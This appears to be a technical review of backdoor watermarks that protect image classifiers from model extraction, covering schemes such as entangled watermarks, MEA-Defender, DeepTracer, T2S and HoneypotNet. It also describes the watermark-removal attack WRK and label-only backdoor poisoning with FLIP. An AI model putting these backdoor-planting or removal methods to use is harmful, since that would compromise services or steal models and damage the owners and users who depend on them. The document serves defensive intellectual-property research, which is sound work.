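An owner who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor in it as a watermark before offering the model through an API. Zhao and colleagues class such watermarks as ownership verification, a defence that helps only after the theft. The owner can easily plant the backdoor in the victim, but getting it into the copy is much harder because the thief trains the copy on the victim's answers to queries that rarely contain the trigger.

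### The ordinary backdoor watermark

Adi and colleagues described the basic scheme in 2018, and researchers still use it as a baseline. The owner collects odd pictures, such as abstract art, chooses a label for each, and adds them to the training data. In the classifier for cars, trucks and frogs, the owner might label one abstract painting "frog" and another "car". A large network has enough spare capacity to memorise these pairs without getting much worse at its main task. The watermark's success rate is the share of these pictures that a suspect model labels as the owner chose.

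*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 50 triggers. A secret key generates the triggers (geometric patterns, for image models) and a random label for each. Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a timestamped fingerprint of the key, so that nobody can send an existing model 50 arbitrary inputs and then claim its answers as a watermark. With ten classes, an unrelated model will match about 5 of the 50 labels by chance.

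### Why extraction usually loses it

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explain the problem with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. As a watermark, the owner also wants it to answer "yes" whenever x₂ = −1, a value that no ordinary customer sends. Writing R for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the victim computes

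R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers "yes" if the total is positive. For ordinary inputs, this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct. At x₂ = −1 it equals x₁, so the answer is "yes" there too.

The thief queries the victim with ordinary inputs and trains a copy that computes 0.96·R(x₁) + 1.08·R(x₂) − 1. On ordinary inputs, this is almost the same as the original. At x₂ = −1, however, the total is at most −0.04, so the copy answers "no" and the watermark is lost. The transfer set contained no inputs with x₂ near −1, so training did not push the copy towards the planted answer.

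Larger networks behave similarly. Jia and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 32 hidden units and used a small white square as the trigger. Digits with the square activated fewer units than ordinary digits did, and mostly different ones. The network therefore works almost like two separate models, and a thief who sends only ordinary digits copies only the part that classifies them.

Poursiami and colleagues tested the scheme on hyperdimensional classifiers, which turn each input into a vector of 10,000 numbers and choose the class whose stored vector points in the most similar direction. The researchers also trained ordinary neural networks for comparison. The four data sets contained handwritten digits, clothing, spoken letters and motion readings from smartphones. The attacker held a fifth of the official training data, none of which the owner had used. The attacker sent this data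 to the victim and trained a new copy on the hard labels it returned.

Every copy failed verification. The neural-network copy of the digit classifier agreed with its victim on 98.5% of inputs, but it matched an average of only 5.0 of the 50 trigger labels, which is what chance would give. The victim matched all 50. Across all models and data sets, the copies averaged between 2.7 and 9.3 matches. The averages were highest on the motion data, which has six classes, making chance matches more common. When the attacker instead took a neural network's weights and continued training them on the same data, at least 49.7 of the 50 matches remained. An ordinary backdoor watermark can therefore identify a stolen file, but it does little against someone who copies the model through its API.

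If the mark disappears because the thief never queries the region around the triggers, a thief who sends more unusual inputs should copy more of it. The results in *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. One watermark tested there uses training pictures with an unrelated pattern, such as a word, added on top. When they copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using 50,000 ordinary pictures and soft labels, the watermark worked on 1.2% of triggers, compared with 84.8% when they used DFME, the data-free attack. DFME sent 20 million synthetic images, many of which probably looked like nothing in the training data.

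### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues try to make the victim recognise the trigger with the same internal features it uses for its main task. A thief who copies the task should then copy the response to the trigger as well. Suppose the victim reads handwritten digits and the owner wants it to classify a "1" with a small square as a "9". The owner proceeds as follows:

1. The owner adds the square to pictures of 1s and labels them "9". A calculation chooses the square's position. A badly chosen trigger, such as a horizontal line near the top, would turn a 1 into something like a 7, and even an unmarked model might then give the planted answer.
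2. The owner can also adjust the triggered pictures with the fast gradient sign method. Some adjustments make an unmarked model less likely to see a 9, and others make the next step easier.
3. During training, the owner alternates several batches of ordinary digits with one batch that mixes triggered 1s and real 9s. On the mixed batches, an extra term in the loss pulls the two kinds of picture together inside the network.

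The extra term uses the soft nearest neighbour loss:

SNNL = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j≠i, y_j=y_i} exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/T) ]

Here x_i is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for picture i, and y_i is the picture's group, either "triggered 1" or "real 9". The numerator measures how close picture i is to the other pictures in its group, and the denominator measures how close it is to all the other pictures in the batch of N. Because of the exponential, near neighbours count far more than distant ones, and the temperature T controls how quickly a picture's influence falls with distance. The fraction is roughly the share of a picture's close neighbours that belong to its own group.

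In an invented example with T = 1, a triggered 1 has only two neighbours, another triggered 1 at distance 1 and a real 9 at distance 3. The triggered neighbour contributes exp(−1²) = 0.368 and the real 9 contributes exp(−3²) = 0.0001. The triggered neighbour's share of the total is therefore 0.9997, and the picture adds −ln(0.9997) = 0.0003 to the loss. If training moves the real 9 to distance 1 as well, the share drops to 0.5 and the picture adds 0.693. The loss is low when the groups form separate clusters and high when they overlap.

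The owner wants overlap, so the full training loss subtracts this term:

L = L_CE − κ · Σ_l SNNL_l

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, the sum runs over the network's layers, and κ sets how much entanglement matters compared with accuracy. Minimising L increases the SNNL, which pushes triggered 1s and real 9s together in each layer. If a thief queries the model with real 9s, the copy may therefore learn features that also respond to the trigger, though it could instead learn other features that distinguish the digits equally well.

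Jia and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary backdoor watermark. In their test, the thief used the victim's training inputs and network design. Each success rate below is the difference between the rates for a marked and an unmarked model.

| Task | Accuracy cost to victim (points) | Success in victim, entangled | Success in copy, ordinary | Success in copy, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
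| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 0.2 | 87.8% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, residual network | 3.3 | 94.2% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken words | 0.6 | 96.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 25.7% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 67.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

On average, entanglement raised the watermark's success rate in copies from 5.8% to 38.4% and lowered the victim's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Even the lowest rate, 18.7%, would support a statistical claim of ownership after just under 100 queries. But the method worked best on the easiest tasks. On CIFAR-10, even the victim barely learned the watermark. Residual networks, whose shortcuts carry each block's input past it unchanged, were also hard to entangle, and most commercial image classifiers are closer to these than to a small digit classifier.

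### Triggers made from the victim's own classes

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) changes the trigger itself. It combines pictures from two ordinary classes into each triggered picture and labels the result as a third class. For the classifier of cars, trucks and frogs, the owner might paste part of a car into a picture of a truck and label the result "frog". Both parts come from the victim's normal subject matter, so the thief's queries should cover them. The owner keeps the two source classes, the way of combining them and the target class secret.

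The training loss has three parts. The first preserves accuracy on normal pictures. The second makes the victim classify the collages as "frog" while keeping its output for them close to its outputs for cars and trucks. These two requirements of the second part conflict, and a compromise would be an output such as 0.30 for car, 0.30 for truck and 0.40 for frog. The third trains the victim to classify any other combination of the two classes as "car" or "truck", which makes the mark harder to discover. An algorithm adjusts the weight of each part during training.

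In Lv and colleagues' tests, the watermark's success rate averaged 82.8% in copies of ordinary classifiers. With three different network designs for victim and copy, it ranged from 55% to 76%. They also used Knockoff Nets to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with unrelated photographs from the Caltech-256 collection. The copy's accuracy was 22.5%, against the victim's 81.8%, but the watermark still worked on 65.4% of triggers.

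Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, use four classes because they argue that two randomly chosen ones cover only a small part of what the victim has learned. They cluster the victim's classes into four groups and pick the most typical class from each. The owner shrinks one picture from each of these classes to a quarter of its size, combines the four into a collage, and labels it with the class to which an unmarked model gives the lowest probability. During training, a coupling loss pulls the network's output for each picture towards the average for its label and away from the averages for other labels, so the collages end up among the real members of the target class.

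DeepTracer also selects which triggers to use. The owner trains a shadow model on the victim's answers and keeps the collages that work on both the victim and the shadow model but fail on an unmarked model. The owner then chooses the 2,000 to which the shadow model gives the planted label with the most confidence. Yang and colleagues report a 0% success rate on unmarked models, but this is less impressive because the selection already discards triggers that work on an unmarked model.

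On CIFAR-10 classifiers copied with Knockoff Nets, DeepTracer had a success rate of 98.8% with soft labels and 74.7% with hard labels, compared with 92.2% and 36.2% for MEA-Defender. The victim lost no accuracy. Most of DeepTracer's success comes from the collages. Without the coupling loss, they worked on 82.3% of triggers in the copy. Adding that loss raised the rate to 94.6%, and selecting the triggers raised it to 98.8%. DeepTracer also had success rates of 97% to 100% against the data-free attack on CIFAR-10, but these results mean little because the copies were only 17% to 26% accurate, too inaccurate to be worth selling.

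### Rehearsing the theft

Mei and colleagues' method, T2S ("Tuning to Survive"), can use almost any trigger. The owner first trains an ordinary watermark into the victim and prepares an unmarked shadow model. Then the owner repeatedly simulates a theft using the shadow model, checks whether it has learned the watermark, and adjusts the victim so that the watermark is more likely to transfer.

Let θ_V be the victim's weights and θ_S the shadow model's. In each round, the shadow model takes a training step towards the victim's answers on ordinary pictures:

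θ_S ← θ_S − λ · ∂L_KD/∂θ_S

L_KD measures the difference between the two models' answers, and λ is the size of the step. The owner then shows the shadow model the triggers and computes L_WM, its error on the planted labels. The size of this error depends on what the shadow model has just learned from the victim, so the owner can trace it back to the victim's weights with the chain rule:

∂L_WM/∂θ_V = (∂L_WM/∂θ_S) · (∂θ_S/∂θ_V)

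Finally, the owner updates the victim to reduce the shadow model's error on the triggers. A second term, whose weight the owner chooses, preserves the victim's accuracy on its main task.

This update works only through the victim's answers to ordinary pictures, because the shadow model is trained on nothing else before the test. The owner adjusts those answers so that a model trained on them will respond to a trigger that was not in its training data. Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise 3s in much the same way, from its teacher's answers to other digits.

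T2S weakens the argument that triggers must resemble the victim's normal inputs. Mei and colleagues trained three kinds of trigger into CIFAR-10 classifiers and measured how often each worked in copies made with soft labels. Rehearsal raised the success rate from 52.3% to 94.5% for pictures from outside the task, and from 31.3% to 99.7% for mixtures of two classes, like those in MEA-Defender. The default trigger is a computed pattern that strengthens the features of one class. The owner adds it to pictures of that class, such as trucks, and labels them as another, such as "frog". Rehearsal raised this trigger's success rate from 3.7% to 99.9%. A trigger far from the thief's queries can therefore transfer to the copy if the victim's answers to those queries carry enough information about it.

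The victim's accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.1% to 89.5%. The computation takes about seven minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on one consumer graphics card, which is manageable for a model of this size, but it needs a lot of memory, which would be a problem for large models. Like the other schemes described so far, T2S requires the owner to retrain the victim, so someone who controls only the model's answers can't use it.

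Mei and colleagues didn't compare T2S with DeepTracer, but both teams tested their watermarks against Knockoff Nets:

| Data set and labels | DeepTracer: copy's accuracy | DeepTracer: success | T2S: copy's accuracy | T2S: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 75.9% | 98.8% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 67.0% | 74.7% | 82.0% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100, soft | 31.4% | 100% | 65.3% | 95.4% |
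| CIFAR-100, hard | 34.2% | 100% | 59.5% | 68.7% |

Neither method does better in every test, and the victims and copies differ too much to rank the two. The T2S results are more useful to an owner because the copies were good enough to compete with the victim. They also suggest that a thief who already has labelled data could weaken the watermark, although such a thief has less reason to steal. When Mei and colleagues trained a smaller model on the victim's answers together with the true labels, the watermark's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.9% and varied widely between runs.

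### Results that don't agree

Researchers usually get better results from their own watermark than other teams do. Mei and colleagues ran the published code for MEA-Defender and got lower success rates than most of those Lv and colleagues reported. When Yang and colleagues tested copies of a CIFAR-100 classifier, none contained the watermark.

The results for entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10 vary even more. Jia and colleagues found a success rate of 18.7% in copies. Mei and colleagues found 15.0% with soft labels and 0.6% with hard labels. Yang and colleagues found 13.0% and 4.7% with Knockoff Nets, but 79.8% and 71.2% with an older attack that makes new queries by altering a few real pictures. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, report more than 99% with two other attacks, one of them ActiveThief.

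The thief's choice of queries probably explains part of this range, and differences in how each team set up the watermark may also contribute. In Xiao and colleagues' version, even an unmarked model gave the planted answer 17.5% of the time. An owner can't predict from these papers whether an entangled watermark would survive a particular theft, and would need to test it on shadow models made with several different attacks. The high rates reported for newer methods deserve the same caution until other teams reproduce them.

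### Removing the watermark from the copy

A thief who suspects a watermark can try to remove it, since they can inspect and change the copy's weights. Older removal methods work in three main ways. Some reconstruct the trigger and train the copy to ignore it. Others prune units that ordinary inputs rarely activate, on the assumption that these units serve the backdoor. Others fine-tune the copy on clean data until the planted response fades.

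Entanglement makes pruning much less effective, because the trigger and the main task share the same units. Jia and colleagues found that a thief who pruned a copy until the watermark's success rate fell below 20% would lose more than 40 percentage points of accuracy. The T2S watermark's success rate stayed above 90% until the thief had deleted about 70% of the weights, well after accuracy had begun to fall sharply. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 99.9% after a second copy was extracted from the first.

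Xiao and colleagues tested eight earlier removal methods on four watermarks, including the entangled watermark and MEA-Defender, and on two backdoors not designed as watermarks. They conclude that the eight methods fail, meaning that none removed every mark. For each watermark, though, at least one method nearly eliminated it. A method that reconstructs triggers reduced the entangled watermark from 99.9% to 12.7%, below the rate for an unmarked model, and a fine-tuning method reduced MEA-Defender from 96.5% to 6.8%. But a thief who doesn't know the trigger can't check which method has worked, and so would want one that removes every mark.

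Xiao and colleagues propose such a method, called WRK (Watermark Removal attacK). It exploits something that most of these watermarks have in common. The owner takes an ordinary picture, alters it and gives it a different label, so the victim must have a border between classes somewhere between the original picture and the altered one. The thief doesn't know where this border lies but can disturb the whole area around ordinary pictures:

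1. The thief takes some labelled pictures from the victim's task. In the main experiment, these amounted to 5% of the data set.
2. The thief makes large changes to some of them with the fast gradient sign method, so that they land in areas where triggered pictures might be.
3. The thief gives the changed pictures random labels.
4. The thief resets the copy's last layer and fine-tunes the copy on the clean and changed pictures together. A penalty keeps the last layer from returning to its old weights.

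The random labels scramble whatever the model had learned about those areas. Ordinary adversarial training, which makes models more robust, uses smaller changes to the inputs and keeps the correct labels, so it moves the decision boundaries much less.

WRK reduced the success rates of all the watermarks and backdoors by at least 88.79 percentage points. The entangled watermark's rate fell by 91.25 points, while the model lost 0.54 points of accuracy. MEA-Defender's rate fell from 96.5% to 7.6%, a slightly smaller drop than with the best older method. Xiao and colleagues say that WRK brings every rate below that of an unmarked model, but this is not true of MEA-Defender in their own results, because an unmarked model gives the planted answer about 1% of the time. If the owner sent 1,000 triggers, the cleaned model would give about 76 planted answers and an unmarked one about 10, so some statistical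 evidence might remain. These results come from marked victims whose weights the attacker held, and a copy that had inherited a weaker mark would leave less evidence.

WRK may also work against T2S, though Mei and colleagues didn't test this. T2S's default trigger is an ordinary picture with an added pattern and a new label, which is the construction WRK targets. DeepTracer's collages look less like any single ordinary picture, but that may not protect them, since WRK succeeded against MEA-Defender, which also uses collages.

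### A watermark made from a whole class

Xiao and colleagues designed their own watermark to resist WRK. The owner collects pictures of many kinds of things unrelated to the victim's task and trains the victim to put them all in one class. For the classifier of cars, trucks and frogs, these might be pictures of bottles, tulips and clocks. The owner does not alter and relabel any ordinary pictures, which would create the kind of border WRK looks for. An unmarked model would spread the unrelated pictures over several classes, so the owner can tell it from a marked one.

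Xiao and colleagues return to triggers from outside the task, which usually don't survive extraction. To help them survive, they make the network represent the unrelated pictures much as it does ordinary ones. They measure the resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each layer, they compare the average representation of the watermark pictures with that of the ordinary pictures. They use the lowest value as the overall score because, they argue, one layer in which the two have nothing in common is enough to stop the watermark from reaching the copy.

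The training loss is

L = L_task − λ₁ · L_sim + λ₂ · L_spread

L_task preserves the victim's accuracy and the planted label. L_sim sums the cosine similarities across layers, and the minus sign makes training increase them. L_spread measures how far apart the watermark pictures would drift in a copy, and training reduces it to keep them together. On CIFAR-10, the watermark's success rate in copies was 57.3% without the last two terms and 91.3% with them. The victim lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on four of the five data sets, but 2.7 points on Imagenette, which has larger pictures.

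The owner also verifies this watermark differently. After WRK, many watermark pictures may no longer get the planted label, but they tend to move together to one other label. Xiao and colleagues therefore add up the shares of watermark pictures that get either label. In an experiment with a victim trained only to keep the pictures together, WRK cut the success rate for the planted label from 100% to 19.6%, but the pictures still formed a clear cluster inside the network.

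By this looser measure, copies scored between 64.7% and 88.7% after both extraction and WRK, compared with 7% to 15% for unmarked models. The paper's abstract gives the minimum as 70.15%, which doesn't match the lowest figure in its results. The gap from unmarked models is still large enough to be useful. But the 88.79-point drop for the older watermarks was measured on the planted label alone, so comparing the two headline figures exaggerates the new watermark's advantage.

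The same team designed the watermark and the attack it resists, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Mei and colleagues' comparison the following year covered three older types of watermark but not this one. WRK changes only pictures from the victim's own task, and a thief who suspects a class-level watermark might do better by fine-tuning the copy on unrelated pictures with random labels.

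## Planting a backdoor through altered answers alone

An owner who can't retrain the victim can still change its answers. Any backdoor then has to reach the copy through the labels.

Ordinary backdoors, like ordinary watermarks, rarely carry over to a copy trained on a model's answers to clean inputs. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, trained a student on a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier's answers to clean pictures, and the trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found the same for four kinds of trigger on ImageNet classifiers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports similar losses in language models.

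### Choosing labels that carry a backdoor

Jha and colleagues also showed that labels alone can plant a backdoor if the attacker chooses them for that purpose. Their method, FLIP, has three steps:

1. The attacker trains an "expert" model with an ordinary backdoor, using pictures that carry the trigger, and saves its weights at many points during training.
2. The attacker searches for soft labels for the clean pictures that would change a model's weights in the same way as the triggered pictures did.
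3. The attacker finds the pictures whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class, and changes their labels to that class.

The second step minimises

‖θ_{k+1} − φ_{k+1}‖² / ‖θ_{k+1} − θ_k‖²

where θ_k is one saved set of weights, θ_{k+1} is the result of a training step that includes triggered pictures, and φ_{k+1} is the result of a step on clean pictures with the new labels. If the two steps always matched exactly, the student would end up with the expert's weights, including the backdoor.

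Changing 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels made the trigger work on 99.4% of pictures and lowered the student's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. softFLIP, a version for distillation, skips the third step and returns the soft labels, which gives a better trade-off between the backdoor and accuracy.

Small triggers are harder to plant. With 1,500 changed labels, a faint wave pattern over the whole picture worked 99.8% of the time, but a trigger of three altered pixels worked 29.9%. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) got almost the same result with the wave pattern. Their patch of nine pixels in one corner worked 32.4% of the time, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% with patches in all four corners. Clean pictures probably contain so little that resembles a tiny patch that changing their labels can't teach a model about it.

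FLIP isn't suitable for an API, because the attacker works out the labels for a collection of pictures known in advance. It still works, though less well, when the attacker knows only part of the collection. An API owner has to answer each query as it arrives, without knowing what the thief will send next, so they need a rule that produces a suitable answer for any picture.

### The honeypot layer

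HoneypotNet, the defence by Wang and colleagues, provides such a rule by replacing the classifier's last layer. The earlier layers turn a picture x into a list of features, F_feat(x), and the last layer turns these into a score for each class. The replacement, called the honeypot layer, has the same form:

H(x) = W · F_feat(x) + b

The owner trains only W and b. The victim network that Wang and colleagues used, a ResNet34, has 512 features. With ten classes, the honeypot layer has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 parameters, compared with about 21 million in the whole network.

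The trigger, δ, is a universal adversarial perturbation. The owner computes it from weaknesses that the copy will probably share with other models, so it is easier to plant than an arbitrary pattern. Wang and colleagues confine it to a square of 6 by 6 pixels on small pictures and 28 by 28 on larger ones, so it resembles a patterned sticker. The 6-by-6 square covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide.

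The loss for the honeypot layer has two parts:

L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), y_target)

L is the cross-entropy loss, F(x) is the victim's original answer and y_target is the target class. The first part keeps the answers to clean pictures close to the original ones. The second trains the layer to output the target class when the trigger is present.

The thief sends only clean pictures, so the second part can affect the copy only if it changes the answers to them. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of the victim's features responds to a green texture. Its value is 5 when the trigger is present and 0.3 for the saloon in the first section's example, which has a green reflection on its door. Training adds this value to the logit for "frog". With the trigger, the saloon's frog logit rises from 0 to 5 and the probability of "frog" rises to 0.705, if the trigger changes nothing else. Without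 the trigger, the logit rises only to 0.3 and the probability from 0.016 to 0.021.

The customer still gets "car", but the thief's transfer set contains a slight association between the green texture and frogs. The copy can learn that association from thousands of answers and then respond strongly to a trigger with a large amount of the texture.

### One round of training

The owner can't compute a trigger on the thief's copy and uses a shadow model instead. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the victim, and 5,000 random photographs from a web collection called CC3M. They chose CC3M because it differs from ImageNet, which their simulated thief would use. Training takes 30 rounds, each with three steps:

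1. **Simulated extraction.** The owner sends some of the photographs through the honeypot layer and trains the shadow model on the answers for five passes.
2. **Trigger update.** The owner changes the trigger so that the shadow model predicts the target class more often.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The owner trains the honeypot layer on the same photographs with the two-part loss and the new trigger.

The basic rule for the second step is

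δ ← δ − ε · sign(E_x[∇_δ L(F_s(x + δ), y_target)])

where F_s is the shadow model and ε is the step size. This resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it reduces the loss for the target class and averages the gradient over many pictures (written E_x), so that one trigger works on all of them. The pictures for this step should resemble the victim's normal subject matter, and the owner can collect them online.

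In the next round, the shadow model learns from the altered layer and should become easier to fool, which lets the owner find a stronger trigger. The shadow model has a smaller role here than in T2S, the watermark by Mei and colleagues, because it is used only to find the trigger. The loss for the honeypot layer doesn't measure whether the shadow model has learned the backdoor, so the training is simpler but aims less directly at planting the backdoor in a stolen copy.

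### How often the trigger worked

Wang and colleagues trained victim models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and images of 200 bird species and 256 kinds of object. They ran five extraction attacks against each model with a budget of 30,000 queries: Knockoff Nets, two versions of ActiveThief, Black-Box Dissector and a 2024 attack called SPSG. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in the copies.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Objects |
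|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 59.35% | 85.71% | 78.31% | 79.13% |
| ActiveThief, most uncertain images | 56.99% | 74.35% | 83.22% | 77.43% |
| ActiveThief, most varied images | 67.49% | 74.63% | 80.27% | 80.80% |
| SPSG | 66.12% | 77.11% | 83.51% | 77.88% |
| Black-Box Dissector | 78.59% | 80.05% | 92.35% | 78.98% |

Without the defence, the rates were between 0.14% and 12.47%, so HoneypotNet clearly plants something in the copies. But both ends of its range, 56.99% and 92.35%, overstate its success. The CIFAR-10 rates include triggered pictures that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of the test set. Without these, the lowest rate drops to 52.29%. The highest rate comes from a copy of the bird classifier that few people would want to use, since it was only 30.5% accurate, compared with 78.4% for the victim. The results on the 256 kinds of object are more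 informative. Copies from the first four attacks were 67% to 73% accurate, not far below the victim's 77.1%, and the trigger worked on 77% to 81% of pictures.

The Black-Box Dissector results are surprising because this attack uses only hard labels, yet the trigger worked better on these copies than on most others. The honeypot layer may change the top class for some of the thief's photographs, many of which show things outside the victim's classes. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Copies trained on hard labels may also be easier to fool, but that can't fully explain the result, because without the defence they gave the planted answer on at most 0.42% of pictures from other classes.

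The defence also made most copies less accurate. These are the results for Knockoff Nets:

| Victim's task | Copy without the defence | Copy with HoneypotNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% | 82.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.66% | 50.59% |
| Birds | 61.25% | 60.04% |
| Objects | 73.25% | 69.03% |

Wang and colleagues treat these small losses as evidence that the service remains useful to customers, but the evidence is indirect because customers receive the honeypot layer's answers, not the copy's. The loss of about four points on the object classifier suggests that some customers may get worse answers too, although the layer may have mainly changed answers to unfamiliar photographs.

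The only other defence in the comparison was DVBW, a method for showing that someone trained a model on a protected data set. It did little better than no defence, but it wasn't designed for extraction attacks. Entangled watermarks or MEA-Defender would have been a harder test, although both require the owner to retrain the victim model.

### Different copies, detection and pruning

Wang and colleagues repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with other architectures for the copy:

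| Copy's architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (same as victim) | 59.4% | 85.7% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| ResNet18 | 59.2% | 69.6% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| ResNet50 | 59.5% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 60.8% |
| VGG16 | 97.2% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 62.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 51.7% | 53.7% | 65.5% | 58.0% |

The backdoor transferred to every architecture tested, though usually less well when the copy's architecture differed from the victim's. The exception was VGG16, an older design that Wang and colleagues describe as less robust. They expect a larger shadow model, or several different ones, to improve the results.

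All five are convolutional networks of moderate size, but a modern thief might prefer a large vision transformer, which processes images differently. Jha and colleagues' work on FLIP offers some evidence that this difference matters. Labels designed for a small residual network planted a backdoor that worked 98% of the time in a ResNet18. A similar attack worked only 40% of the time in a large pre-trained transformer whose last layer they fine-tuned. HoneypotNet's trigger might also be weaker in a transformer.

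Wang and colleagues also tested whether a thief could find or remove the backdoor. To detect it, they used Cognitive Distillation, which finds the smallest part of a picture that still produces the model's prediction. This part should be unusually small if the prediction depends on a planted trigger. With HoneypotNet, it was very similar in size for clean and triggered pictures, so a thief couldn't use it to filter out triggered inputs. To remove the backdoor, they used Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which makes the model unlearn and then relearn clean pictures to identify the units responsible. With 500 or 1,000 clean pictures, it had little effect on the trigger's success rate in a CIFAR-10 copy.

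Wang and colleagues tested HoneypotNet against only one detector and one pruning method. They didn't test the most obvious countermeasure, adversarial training, which a thief could try because the trigger is an adversarial perturbation. WRK, the removal attack by Xiao and colleagues, might also work, because the trigger is a patch on an ordinary picture.

### Whether the service obeys the trigger

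Customers of a service protected by HoneypotNet get their answers from the honeypot layer, and the second part of that layer's loss trains it to return the target class when a picture contains the trigger patch. Anyone who has the patch could therefore paste it onto a picture and make the service return that class. If the service checked medical scans and the target class were "healthy", this could hide a disease. Wang and colleagues say that HoneypotNet poses no additional security risk to the victim model because the backdoor is only in the honeypot layer. This is true of the original weights, but not of the service that customers use.

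The owner can keep the trigger secret until the first ownership test, when the owner sends triggered pictures to the suspect. The suspect can save them and notice that they all contain the same square. A thief might also compute a similar trigger from the copy, since the method depends on triggers transferring between models.

An owner can reduce the danger by choosing a harmless target class. The owner can also check each query for the patch and use the original last layer when it is present. This would stop someone who has copied the exact patch but might miss a variant that a thief has computed. Ordinary classifiers also have weaknesses of this kind, so HoneypotNet makes an existing risk worse.

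### Whether an unrelated model might respond

A transferable trigger can also cause a false accusation. Wang and colleagues tested patches from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 pixels on CIFAR-10. Above 6 by 6, the trigger's success rate rose sharply on the undefended victim, which had no backdoor. A patch of that size might also fool an honest competitor's model. They chose 6 by 6 for their main CIFAR tests, but the safe size could differ for other models and kinds of picture.

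With the chosen sizes, copies of the undefended victim put at most 2% of triggered pictures from other classes into the target class. These copies are a good control in one respect, because they should share more of the victim's weaknesses than an independent model would.

All the undefended copies had the ResNet34 architecture, so there was no undefended control for VGG16, the architecture on which the CIFAR-10 trigger worked 97% of the time. Without one, we can't tell how much of that rate comes from the backdoor and how much from the network's general weakness. Before accusing anyone of theft, an owner should test the trigger on independent models with several architectures.

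The owner has to leave pictures from the target class out of the verification set. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rate above 10% could count as evidence of copying. If those pictures were included, undefended CIFAR-10 copies would exceed that threshold in four of the five attacks.

### Other queries and better-informed thieves

Wang and colleagues left out data-free attacks as impractical, but the diffusion attack in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* weakens that reason. With 5,000 queries and soft labels, it produced a CIFAR-10 copy that was 88.8% accurate, compared with 93.9% for the victim. HoneypotNet might still work against a diffusion attack because the generated images look like photographs, but this would need testing.

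Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on how the choice of queries affects a different backdoor. They search for a pattern that already recurs in clean pictures, such as similar 4 by 4 patches in the bottom right corner. They relabel the pictures that contain it as the target class and train the teacher on them. To activate the backdoor, the attacker pastes the pattern into another picture. Because the pattern occurs naturally, clean queries contain it, and the teacher's answers reveal its association with the target class.

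This backdoor worked on 94.8% to 99.0% of pictures with the trigger in students trained on ImageNet. It also passed to students trained on unrelated photographs, but its success rate fell to 0% when the queries came from a subset without the target class. The owner has to retrain the teacher, whose accuracy fell from 76.7% to 73.1% with a patch trigger and to 74.6% with a trigger based on the picture's broad patterns of light and dark. These results are a reason to also test HoneypotNet with queries that contain few pictures the victim would put in the target class.

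Lee and colleagues also warn that universal adversarial perturbations may be fragile when someone preprocesses the pictures or uses a different architecture. HoneypotNet coped fairly well with different architectures. Preprocessing could be a more serious problem, because the trigger is a small square in a fixed place. If the copy's operator crops, shifts or blurs incoming pictures, the square may no longer work.

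A thief who expects altered answers could also check them before training. Dey and Islam tested such checks on FLIP. They ran the pictures through DINOv2, a public network that was not trained on these labels, and compared each picture's label with those of its nearest neighbours. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat" but most of its neighbours are labelled "dog", its label is suspicious.

In their test on dogs and cats, a randomly chosen altered label had a 96.7% chance of looking more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. When they took the features from a model trained on the altered labels, that chance fell to 54.6%, barely better than guessing. They then deleted suspicious examples using a related check, which compares each picture with the average for each class, and retrained the model. This removed the backdoor for one pair of classes but left about a quarter of the attack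 for three other pairs.

Such a check would probably find less in HoneypotNet's answers. FLIP gives 3% of the pictures a wrong label, whereas the honeypot layer can spread small changes over all its answers. Also, the thief's photographs often have no correct label among the victim's classes. The thief could still look for similar pictures that receive different probabilities, but Dey and Islam didn't test this.

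### Neural Honeytrace

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Honeytrace*, mark a model's answers without training anything. They argue that watermarks reach copies because the victim gives the target class more probability when a query resembles the trigger. A copy trained on many such answers learns this relationship and extends it to the trigger. If that is right, the owner can measure the resemblance and change the answers directly:

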